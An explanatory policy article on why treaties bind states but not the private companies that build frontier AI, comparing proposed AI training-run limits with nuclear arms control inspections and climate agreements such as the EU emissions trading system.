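# Private AI companies and the limits of nuclear and climate treaties

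## Why treaties bind states while frontier AI is held by companies

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. It creates duties for the states that consent to it, called its parties, and for almost nobody else. Nuclear arms control treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change both work this way. Treaties are an awkward fit for advanced artificial intelligence because private companies build most of it. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best-known American ones, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent in China. None of them can become a party to a treaty of the usual kind. An AI treaty would reach them through the laws of the states where they operate, so its effect would depend largely on how well those laws impose the treaty's duties on companies.

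The Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology that United Nations member states adopted in 2024, treats states and companies differently. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that the states committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

### Parties, jurisdiction and private conduct

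A treaty binds only its parties, which limits what an AI treaty could do even before companies are considered. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and would probably not be a party to an AI treaty either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Taiwan still considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency, and suggests the same approach for chips.

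Jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over people, companies and places, rests mainly on territory and nationality. A company is most directly subject to the law of its home state, where it is incorporated or has its main operations. Territory and nationality can give different governments authority over the same project. If a Californian company trains a model in a rented data centre in the Gulf, the United States has authority over the company and the host country has authority over the building. If the United States has joined the treaty and the host country has not, only the United States has obligations to the other parties.

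A treaty duty normally binds a company only after the state passes implementing legislation, a national law that applies the duty to people and companies under its jurisdiction. Courts in some countries apply certain treaties directly, but a limit on AI training would need a regulator and penalties, which come from statutes. Until such a statute exists, a company that does what the treaty forbids may not be breaking any law.

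Deep-seabed mining offers the clearest answer to what a state owes if it passes the law and the company disobeys anyway. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) recounts that Nauru and Tonga had each sponsored a commercial company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., to explore the international seabed. In 2010 Nauru, worried about what it might have to pay if something went wrong, asked for a legal opinion on how far a sponsoring state is liable. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave its opinion in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

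Seabed mining poses the same difficulty as AI, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea binds only states, yet companies do much of the mining. The convention therefore requires every private contractor to be sponsored by its state of nationality, which must be a party to the convention. If another state or its nationals control the contractor, that state must sponsor it as well. Sponsoring states have a "responsibility to ensure" that the contractor follows the rules. The ITLOS chamber read those words as a duty of conduct, which requires the state to "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" but not to guarantee the outcome. International lawyers call this due diligence, a duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm by private actors whom the state can control. Under the convention's safe harbour, a sponsoring state does not pay for damage that its contractor causes if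 the state has adopted laws and administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

Attribution is the separate question of when a private act counts as the state's own. Under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles from 2001 that courts treat as the standard statement of the law, a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as an army or a ministry. Article 8 covers private actors whom the state directs or controls, a test that is hard to meet. As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that a state could finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan its operation as a whole, and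 still lack "effective control". A later tribunal used a looser test of "overall control", but the drafters of the 2001 articles kept the stricter one. Under that test, government contracts or subsidies seem very unlikely to turn an AI company's training run into an act of the state, so the state's legal exposure comes from its own failure to regulate.

Some lawyers think this exposure already exists, without any new treaty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states must regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life, read together with the precautionary principle (the idea that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against grave harm). They concede that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle remains in dispute. Even if they are right, the duty they describe would include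 no numerical limit, inspections or deadline. The one binding treaty they point to, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, does not provide these either. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, and it does not specifically address extinction risk.

### One duty, from treaty text to data centre

Suppose a treaty's only rule is that training runs above a set size need approval. A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's internal parameters, and its size is usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

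Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written treaty language for this. Article IV of their draft has each party agree not to conduct training runs above a strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the party must first report the run to an international technical body, with the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve it in writing. The strict threshold is low enough to ban new runs the size of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the same paper's estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Other drafts are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four name a limit, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

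Each party's legislature would next pass a law that forbids unapproved training runs above the threshold, names a regulator and sets penalties. A US executive order of October 2023 did a small part of this by using 10²⁶ FLOP as the trigger for extra scrutiny. The Trump administration revoked the order without breaching any treaty, because none required the United States to keep it. Had a treaty been in force, the same revocation could have breached US obligations to every other party, which is most of what a treaty adds at this step.

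The licence is the next level down from the statute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how licensing might develop. At first, companies would only notify the government of planned training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases that nuclear plant operators file. Eventually the regulator might have to approve the run beforehand, as regulators do for rocket launches. The company would also have to describe how it protects the model from theft.

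Finally, a licence means little if nobody can check how the chips are used, so Belfield would have the largest data centres send usage reports to auditors. One method he describes sends a cryptographic challenge to chips picked at random. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the test reveals nothing to the auditor about the content of the work. Inspectors could then visit to check that the hardware matches the reports. If a company refused oversight, he would have the government stop it from accumulating the chips. Scher and colleagues go further and would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

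Now let the company disobey. It has broken the statute and its licence. It has not broken the treaty, because it never owed the treaty anything. Whether its home state has done so depends on what the state did. If courts read the duty as one of due diligence, the cases come out roughly like this:

| What happened | The company | The home state |
|---|---|---|
| The state passed no law, and the company trained above the limit | Broke no national law | In breach, through its own omission |
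| The company hid the run; a competent regulator found it, halted it and reported it | Broke the statute and its licence | Probably not in breach |
| The regulator knew about the run and let it finish | Broke the statute | In breach, for lack of due diligence |
| A ministry directed the company to carry out the run | Acted on the state's instructions | In breach directly, because the act counts as the state's own |

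The second row is troubling because the state has behaved well and no party has a legal complaint, yet the model exists. Money can repair some of the damage from seabed pollution, but Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligent system that could kill everyone, and they say its creation must not happen even once. That may be why Article I of their draft requires each party to "prohibit" and also "prevent" such development. A tribunal might read "prevent" as a promise that no such development will occur, which would put the state in breach in the second row too. That reading would give governments a stronger reason to watch their companies closely, but it would also make the treaty harder to sign, since a government would be answerable for a firm that had deceived it. Article IV softens the problem by requiring a party that discovers an illegal run to report it and stop it.

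### Few companies, two leading home states

One practical advantage of the chain is that it would not need to reach many firms. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies because frontier training is so expensive. He projected that a frontier run in 2030 might need a five-gigawatt data centre, about the energy demand of a city of a million people, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up can raise that much. He also says that large algorithmic gains, or methods for spreading training over many sites, would undermine this argument by letting smaller groups back in.

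The leading companies are based in even fewer states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state. Scher and colleagues (2025) estimated that if American development halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap changes over time, but both estimates put the United States and China in front. The Chinese developers are also companies, though they are regulated under a more state-centred system than the American ones.

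Computing power depends on an even narrower set of suppliers. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher said that Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes many of their key components, and the Dutch firm ASML builds key machines for that manufacture. He guessed that about three factories in the world make all the logic dies, the processing part of an AI chip, but called this speculative. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, whereas each controlled dual-use good in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

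These counts show who makes the chips, but give less information about who owns them after they leave the factory. The largest data centres are easy to find because they draw as much power as a town and their owners advertise them. Scher admits that smaller ones are much harder to locate. A government can therefore easily identify the companies with the largest data centres, but would have to work harder to be sure about the rest.

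The machine-learning work behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but industry now leads. Companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025). The share of new AI PhDs going to industry also rose, from about 20 percent two decades ago to about 70 percent by the early 2020s.

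The companies that hold the models and employ the staff also make the decisions about frontier AI. They choose what to train, how much computing power to use, what safeguards to add, and who may use the result and for what. They also decide when to release a model, hold one back or stop a training run, as the training pauses of 2026 showed. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned about a new leading model when its maker announced it publicly or chose to tell them earlier. The United States has since arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release, but Chesterman notes that companies take part voluntarily. An AI treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would take several of these decisions away from companies.

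### The two templates

Drafters of an AI treaty usually look first to nuclear arms control, which limits things that states own. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the START treaty of 1991 required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Each government owned the warheads and ordered the tests, so it could comply by instructing its own armed forces. Scher uses nuclear precedents to argue for a treaty to halt AI development, but acknowledges that one way they differ from AI is that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, while large companies do most AI development. Civilian nuclear power is closer to AI, because the NPT relies on inspections at civilian facilities that the state may not own.

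Under climate agreements, by contrast, states promise to cut emissions, but power companies, steelmakers and airlines have to do much of the cutting. Harro van Asselt's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, published on Völkerrechtsblog, highlights the court's finding that the Paris Agreement obliges states to take domestic measures with due diligence, including measures that cover private activities (United Nations, 2025). A state may be responsible if it fails to limit by law the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction, according to a passage of the opinion reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). A University of Auckland commentary observes that the opinion pays relatively little attention to private actors, and suggests that this may even strengthen it by keeping the focus on governments.

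Climate treaties are a closer match for AI than nuclear treaties, since in both climate and AI the state must change what someone else does. But a steelmaker's emissions are a by-product, and it can in principle make the same steel with less of them. A frontier AI developer sells the capability of its models, and training a more capable one is what the treaty would forbid or ration. Large sums are also at stake. Scher compares the roughly $10 billion market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments restricted in 1987 with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing an annual market with a company's total value overstates the difference, though hardly by enough to reverse it. Finke expects firms with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would lift the limits, whether or not the danger had passed.

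Neither template, then, had to deal with this at its centre: what changes when the restricted activity is a private firm's main business?

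## How nuclear arms control dealt with companies

Many people argue that nuclear arms control never had to deal with companies, because governments owned the technology. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, reports this as a common objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which governments closely guard, and AI safety, which private industry has a strong role in defining.

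The contrast is accurate for finished weapons, but companies ran the plants that made them. Companies also came to own reactors and fuel in civilian nuclear power, where most international inspection happens.

### Who owned the bomb plants, and who ran them

The U.S. government's monopoly became law a year after Hiroshima. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Existing owners lost title to their material and received compensation. The commission also became the sole owner of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, though smaller research facilities could stay in private hands. The act also forbade people to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing such material abroad, so a company could not escape the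 law by moving its plant.

The state also kept the warheads. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission held almost the entire stockpile during Truman's presidency, for fear that the military might use it prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces held nearly every weapon but could not use any without presidential authority.

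The same act let the commission hire private firms to produce fissionable material in government plants if they reported on their activities, accepted frequent inspection and did not subcontract without permission. The president decided at least once a year how much material they would produce.

This arrangement dated from the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the firm hesitated because the job would drain its technical staff and its engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely. It accepted in December 1942, but refused any profit and took a fixed fee of one dollar because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War. The government got all the patents and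 covered the company against any losses. DuPont also insisted on complete control of the project.

DuPont left Hanford in 1946, although the secretary of war had pleaded with its president to keep the company there. General Electric later ran the plant, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. The government could manage without DuPont because it owned the reactors and needed only a new operator. If a frontier AI developer left a government project today, it would take the models, most of the staff and perhaps the data centre with it.

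Contractors still run the American weapons complex. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, counts eight government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories and production sites (*National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2025). According to another GAO report (2025), these contractors produce or procure thousands of parts for the stockpile. Although the government owns the sites, the responsible agency and Congress have had trouble working out what whole programmes cost, because each contractor tracks its spending in its own way. This accounting problem does not suggest that anyone has lost track of warheads, but it does suggest that public ownership of AI laboratories would not by itself tell officials what was going on inside them.

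Civilian nuclear power moved further from state ownership. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licence, but section 52 kept the fuel in government ownership. Ten years later, in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) announced the end of that rule, which he said no longer suited a growing civilian industry. He promised that the government would keep the necessary control. A section of the 1964 law, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the notes to the US Code, preserved the existing powers to regulate nuclear materials and plants and to control exports. The United States therefore gave up its title to the fuel but kept its power to license, inspect and forbid. AI regulators would start from roughly the same position, with private owners and whatever licensing powers the legislature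 grants.

### International inspectors in private plants

The 1968 NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounts and inspections used to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. They apply whether a ministry or a private utility owns the reactor.

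The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes its inspection agreements with states, not with the utilities that run nuclear plants. Under the standard agreement, which the agency drew up in the early 1970s, the state must run a national system of accounts for nuclear material. The state makes operators measure and record their material, then collects the figures and sends them to the agency. IAEA inspectors check these records against what is in the plant by counting fuel assemblies, taking samples, and checking seals and cameras. On routine visits, they may go only to agreed points in the plant. The agency must protect any commercial secrets it learns.

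The core of the method is a sum, done for each part of a plant over a set period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Apart from measurement error, a plant's records should match the nuclear material it holds. In a large plant, that error can be a serious problem. If a company handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within one percent, measurement error alone might explain a gap of 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. Cameras and seals are used partly to detect losses that accounting could miss.

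If the gap is too large and nobody can explain it, the IAEA's board takes the matter up with the state and can report it to the UN Security Council. Only the state can fine the operator or withdraw its licence.

The system also depended heavily on what states chose to declare. According to Carl Robichaud's history of non-proliferation in the magazine Asterisk, in the 1990s the IAEA discovered secret plutonium extraction in Romania and North Korea and a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In all three cases, the government was responsible. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access but applies only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it. Safeguards are designed for a state that may deceive the inspectors, perhaps with its operators' help. An AI treaty would also have to deal with a company that deceives its own government, because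 the government's declarations would then be wrong even if every official were honest.

The NPT does not require any of this from the five nuclear-weapon states. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose their secrets while American competitors escaped both. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed similar voluntary offer agreements. Each state offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA picks which, if any, to inspect.

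The American agreement took effect in 1980, and the US regulator wrote the agreement's reporting and access duties into the rules for licensed companies. The IAEA has picked few American plants to inspect, because it has little reason to spend its budget checking whether a country with thousands of warheads is diverting fuel to make more. The United States can also take a facility off the list. The offer met the complaint about unequal treatment, at least on paper, but was never meant to restrain the American nuclear industry.

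### Euratom's duties on operators

In Western Europe, the 1957 treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) imposes duties directly on companies, an exception to the rule that treaties bind only states. Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or operates a plant that produces, separates or otherwise uses nuclear materials must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the European Commission. Article 79 also requires them to keep operating records so that the Commission can account for the materials.

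Article 81 gives the Commission's inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people connected with these materials. If a company refuses to let them in, the Commission applies to the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards.

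Article 83 sets out what can happen to a company that breaks the rules, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an outside administrator or board, which the Commission and the company's state appoint together;
- withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear materials.

The list includes no fines. The power to take away a company's fuel is consistent with Article 86, which makes special fissile materials (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) the property of the Community. Companies have an unlimited right to use materials they have properly obtained, but they do not own them. Euratom thus kept public ownership of these materials even after the United States had given it up.

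In 1990 the European Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel manufacturer at Lingen in Germany, under administration. The firm had sent enriched uranium to the United States in containers that it believed to be empty. It sued, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993. An international body had taken over part of the running of a private firm because of a bookkeeping failure, even though nobody was building a bomb. The IAEA has no power to do this.

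Euratom safeguards also cover civilian plants in France, and covered those in Britain until it left Euratom in 2020, even though both countries have nuclear weapons. Article 84 exempts material meant for defence. The French and British cases show that a nuclear-weapon state can accept compulsory international inspection of its civilian industry. But Euratom works through a common court whose rulings take effect in national law, and it developed among states that were already merging parts of their economies. The United States and China share no such court, and it is hard to imagine them creating one for AI.

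### Soviet inspectors at a company's gate

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's factories without a common court. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could still make the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors stationed permanently outside the Votkinsk plant, which assembled the SS-25.

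The Soviet Union received the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules. Hercules had made rocket motors there for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors watched the exits and could check vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile stage. They could not move freely through the factory, so Hercules could continue with other secret work.

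Hercules was never a party to the INF Treaty. If its plant had shipped a banned missile, the United States would have been in breach, and the US government would have had to deal with Hercules under American law. The risk was manageable because the company made Pershing motors for the government and could hardly sell them to anyone else, so it had no market once the government agreed to give up the missile. McNamara notes that the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, long after the right to station inspectors at the two plants had expired.

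### Resolution 1540 and private suppliers

Export controls gave the regime another way to restrict companies. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier states drew up common lists of equipment they would export only under safeguards, and wrote these into national law. The network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan evaded many of these controls. For example, it obtained centrifuge parts for Libya from an ordinary engineering firm in Malaysia, which said it had not known what they were for.

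The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the network came to light. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and secure related materials, police their borders and control exports, with penalties for violations. The resolution also calls on states to inform companies of their obligations under these laws.

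Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, Resolution 1540 binds all member states, including those that never joined the NPT. A similar resolution on AI would help prevent companies from avoiding a treaty by moving to a country that had not signed it. It would do much less about the leading developers, because the United States and China can each veto any resolution. Resolution 1540 also defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so an AI company with a government licence would probably fall outside the definition. A resolution modelled on 1540 could require every country to outlaw unlicensed training, but each home state could still decide what to license.

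### One AI laboratory under the nuclear rules

Take a Californian developer that trains a model above an agreed limit and tells nobody. The four instruments would deal with it very differently:

| Instrument copied | Who declares | Who is inspected | Who is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | The United States, using the company's figures | The company's data centre, by an international agency | The United States, if its declaration is false; the company only under American law |
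| Euratom | The company, directly to an international body | The data centre, under a court order if necessary | The company, which could lose its chips or be put under an administrator |
| INF Treaty | The United States, to China | A few listed sites, by resident Chinese inspectors | The United States |
| Resolution 1540 | The United States, in reports on its laws | No one, at the international level | The United States, if it lacks an adequate law; the company only under that law |

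If drafters of an AI treaty copied the whole NPT and not just Article III, the United States and China would be in the position of nuclear-weapon states and would not have to accept inspections. Inspectors would have a right to enter data centres in Brazil or Germany, but could enter those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba only if the US or Chinese government offered.

The NPT could work despite this imbalance because its safeguards were meant only to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The five states already had it, and other negotiations dealt with the size of their arsenals. If the danger in AI comes from the most capable systems, inspections matter most in the countries that lead in AI. In that case, the INF Treaty is a better precedent because the two leading nuclear powers inspected each other, as the United States and China would under the draft by Scher and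 colleagues.

Monitoring the gate would be less useful at a data centre than it was in Utah. Inspectors could count the chips arriving by truck, but the finished model can leave over a cable. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stress that nuclear materials give off measurable signatures, so routine inspections can detect even the tiniest traces. Inspectors also check plutonium stocks for missing material, but no equivalent check would reveal that a model had been copied, because the developer still has the original.

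The NPT did not take any company's commercial product off the market, because there was no lawful private trade in bombs. The American government owned the warheads it gave up, had ordered the missiles that Hercules helped to build, and paid DuPont's costs, so it could comply with a treaty by cancelling orders. Civilian nuclear companies were more independent, but safeguards did not reduce their sales. A utility can sell just as much electricity while inspectors count its fuel.

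A frontier AI developer sells its product mostly to private customers, so the government cannot end the demand by cancelling an order. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the same system that helps scientists make new drug compounds might help a terrorist make neurotoxins, whereas enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose. Röhrlich, however, writes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where the line between peaceful and military uses lay, and that the line was itself negotiated. Governments could presumably negotiate one for AI too, but a limit on training would still restrict part of the product range of a few very large companies, which would have strong reasons to fight over where it was set.

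Nuclear history offers some guidance on handling the costs of such a limit. The 1946 act compensated people who lost title to their material, and the wartime contract protected DuPont from liability. Compensating AI companies in the same way would be far more expensive, if it were possible at all. Protecting them from liability could encourage them to take risks if they kept their profits while the government covered their losses. DuPont had little financial reason to cut corners because its fee was only one dollar.

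### Private actors and the nuclear analogy

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz lists several differences between AI and nuclear technology that these works acknowledge, including "the dominant role of private industry versus early state control". She also lists that AI is software, advances unusually fast, and is hard to monitor, and that governments do not agree on its risks as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

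Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms and two from governments in 2023, and they worry that companies have strong incentives to find loopholes in government controls. McNamara worries that the US government, which wants its companies to be safe but also to stay ahead for military reasons, may hold back from regulation that could slow them down.

Some critics of the analogy do not focus on private companies. Afina and Lewis base their case mainly on the physical nature of nuclear materials, and would look to drug regulation instead. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues mainly that AI is useful almost everywhere and has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium. It adds that companies have a profit incentive to make trained models widely available. Nuclear suppliers also wanted to sell, but their customers could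 not copy reactor fuel and pass it on.

Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful despite the differences. Many of the works she reviewed use nuclear history as something other than a template. Some borrow terms such as deterrence and stability to describe more exactly how competition over AI differs. Others look for warnings, and she argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Still others cite 1940s proposals, such as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of dangerous nuclear work, to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before.

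Her argument works well for the voluntary offers, which were a sensible concession in 1967 for the same reasons that a drafter should not copy them for AI. The argument also depends on an accurate account of nuclear history. Someone who believes that governments did everything themselves will overlook the contractors at Hanford and the inspectors at Lingen, and may conclude that nuclear history offers no lessons about companies. Hatz's phrase "early state control" does not rule out a different arrangement later.

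The works on domestic safety regulation are the most optimistic in her review and deal most directly with companies. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as modern nuclear regulation does. Others would have private auditors check a company's governance and security under public oversight, while a public body tests the models for the most serious dangers. Nuclear regulators already apply similar ideas to private operators, so the proposals do not depend on who owns the technology, but they do require a home state willing to enforce them against its own most valuable firms.

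To put pressure on that state, Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space and so gives governments a reason to supervise them. This is stricter than due diligence, since a state might be held responsible for a company's hidden training run even if its regulator had found and stopped it.

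## How climate agreements deal with corporate emitters

When climate talks began around 1990, companies ran most of the West's power stations, steelworks and oil fields, so negotiators could not rely on government ownership the way arms negotiators had.

Only states and the European Union are parties to the climate treaties, which left each government to deal with its own companies. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 set the goal of avoiding dangerous interference with the climate, and required its parties to report their emissions and adopt programmes to limit them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries fixed targets for 2008 to 2012, which averaged about five percent below 1990 levels. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. Canada was on course to miss its target by a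 wide margin, so it withdrew from the protocol and never made up the shortfall.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each party choose its own target. Article 4 requires every party to submit a national pledge, renew it every five years, and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it. Missing the target is not in itself a breach, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice.

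### From a national pledge to a power plant's bill

The European Union has one of the most complete sets of laws for turning a climate pledge into obligations on companies. Under the Paris Agreement, it promised to cut net emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and in 2021 it wrote that promise into the European Climate Law. It has since added a binding target of a 90 percent cut by 2040. According to the European Commission's *Voorstel ETS herziening* (2026), the new target obliges the EU to revise its other climate laws to match.

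The EU regulates its largest polluters through the Emissions Trading System. The system covers sectors that produce about 40 percent of EU emissions, and those sectors must cut their emissions to 62 percent below the 2005 level by 2030, according to The Hague Court of Appeal's *Shell Plc v Milieudefensie* (2024). In 2024 the system applied to 8,704 power and industrial installations, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, according to the Council of the EU.

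The EU caps the total emissions of the companies in its carbon market and issues allowances to match. Each allowance permits one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, reports that the cap shrinks every year, by 4.3 percent of a fixed baseline until 2027 and by 4.4 percent from 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*, companies buy about 57 percent of the allowances at auction and get the rest free, and the auctions raised around €43 billion in 2025.

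A power plant needs a permit from its national regulator, which must also approve its monitoring plan. The plant calculates its emissions, usually from the fuel it burns, and an accredited outside verifier checks its annual report. The plant must then hand over one allowance for each tonne it emitted. Most power plants have to buy all their allowances.

Suppose a plant emits 1,000,000 tonnes in a year but has bought only 900,000 allowances. It can buy the missing 100,000 from another company or at auction. In May 2025 they cost about €70 each, according to FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on REPowerEU supply* (2025). If the plant misses the deadline, it owes a penalty of €100 per tonne in 2013 prices:

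| | Buys in time | Misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, 100,000 × €100 | None | €10 million |
| Missing allowances, 100,000 × €70 | €7 million | €7 million, a year later |
| Total | €7 million | €17 million |

The penalty rises with European consumer prices, which have gone up by roughly a third since 2013, so it is probably around €130 per tonne today. The late plant would pay a penalty of about €20 million and still owe the allowances. Otherwise, a company could pay the penalty instead of buying allowances whenever allowances cost more. Austria's statute, which Jusline reproduces, uses the same penalty formula for companies that join the trading system later this decade.

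Like the AI company that hid a training run from a competent regulator, the plant has broken national law without putting its government in breach of the treaty. But this does little harm to the climate, because the plant must hand over the missing allowances the next year, so somebody has to emit less.

Emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System had fallen by more than 37 percent, according to a 2023 European Commission report that the Hague court cites. Cheaper wind and solar power probably account for part of the drop. The system's free allowances are meant to prevent carbon leakage, which happens when a company moves production to a country with looser rules. The EU is replacing some of them with a levy on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods. But the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*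 sets out a plan to keep free allowances after 2030 for companies that invest in cleaner production inside the EU.

### Credits, airlines and ships

Companies appear in the climate treaties mainly as sellers of credits. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a company could pay for a project that cut emissions in a developing country, such as an Indian wind farm, and receive a credit for each tonne saved. Industrialised countries could count these credits towards their targets, and companies could use a limited number in the EU's emissions trading system. The host government had to approve the project, a private auditor checked the figures, and an international board decided whether to issue credits. The board dealt with companies directly and could reject their projects, but it could not make them cut emissions because taking part was voluntary.

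The number of credits depended on a guess about what would have happened without the project:

*credits = estimated emissions without the project − actual emissions − any increase the project causes elsewhere*

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions below an estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted. The company, the host country and the buyer of the credits all gained from a high estimate, and the company paid the auditor who checked it. Some Chinese and Indian factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, and some factories appear to have produced extra HFC-23 to destroy it. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. In 2016 the Öko-Institut, a German research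 organisation, estimated that 85 percent of the mechanism's projects it examined were unlikely to have delivered the extra cuts they claimed.

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement sets up a successor to the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which "public and private entities" can join if a party authorises them. An international supervisory body approves methods and issues credits, each representing one tonne of emissions cut or removed. When a host country authorises the sale of a credit for use towards another country's target, it must add that tonne back to its own emissions count, so that two governments do not claim the same cut.

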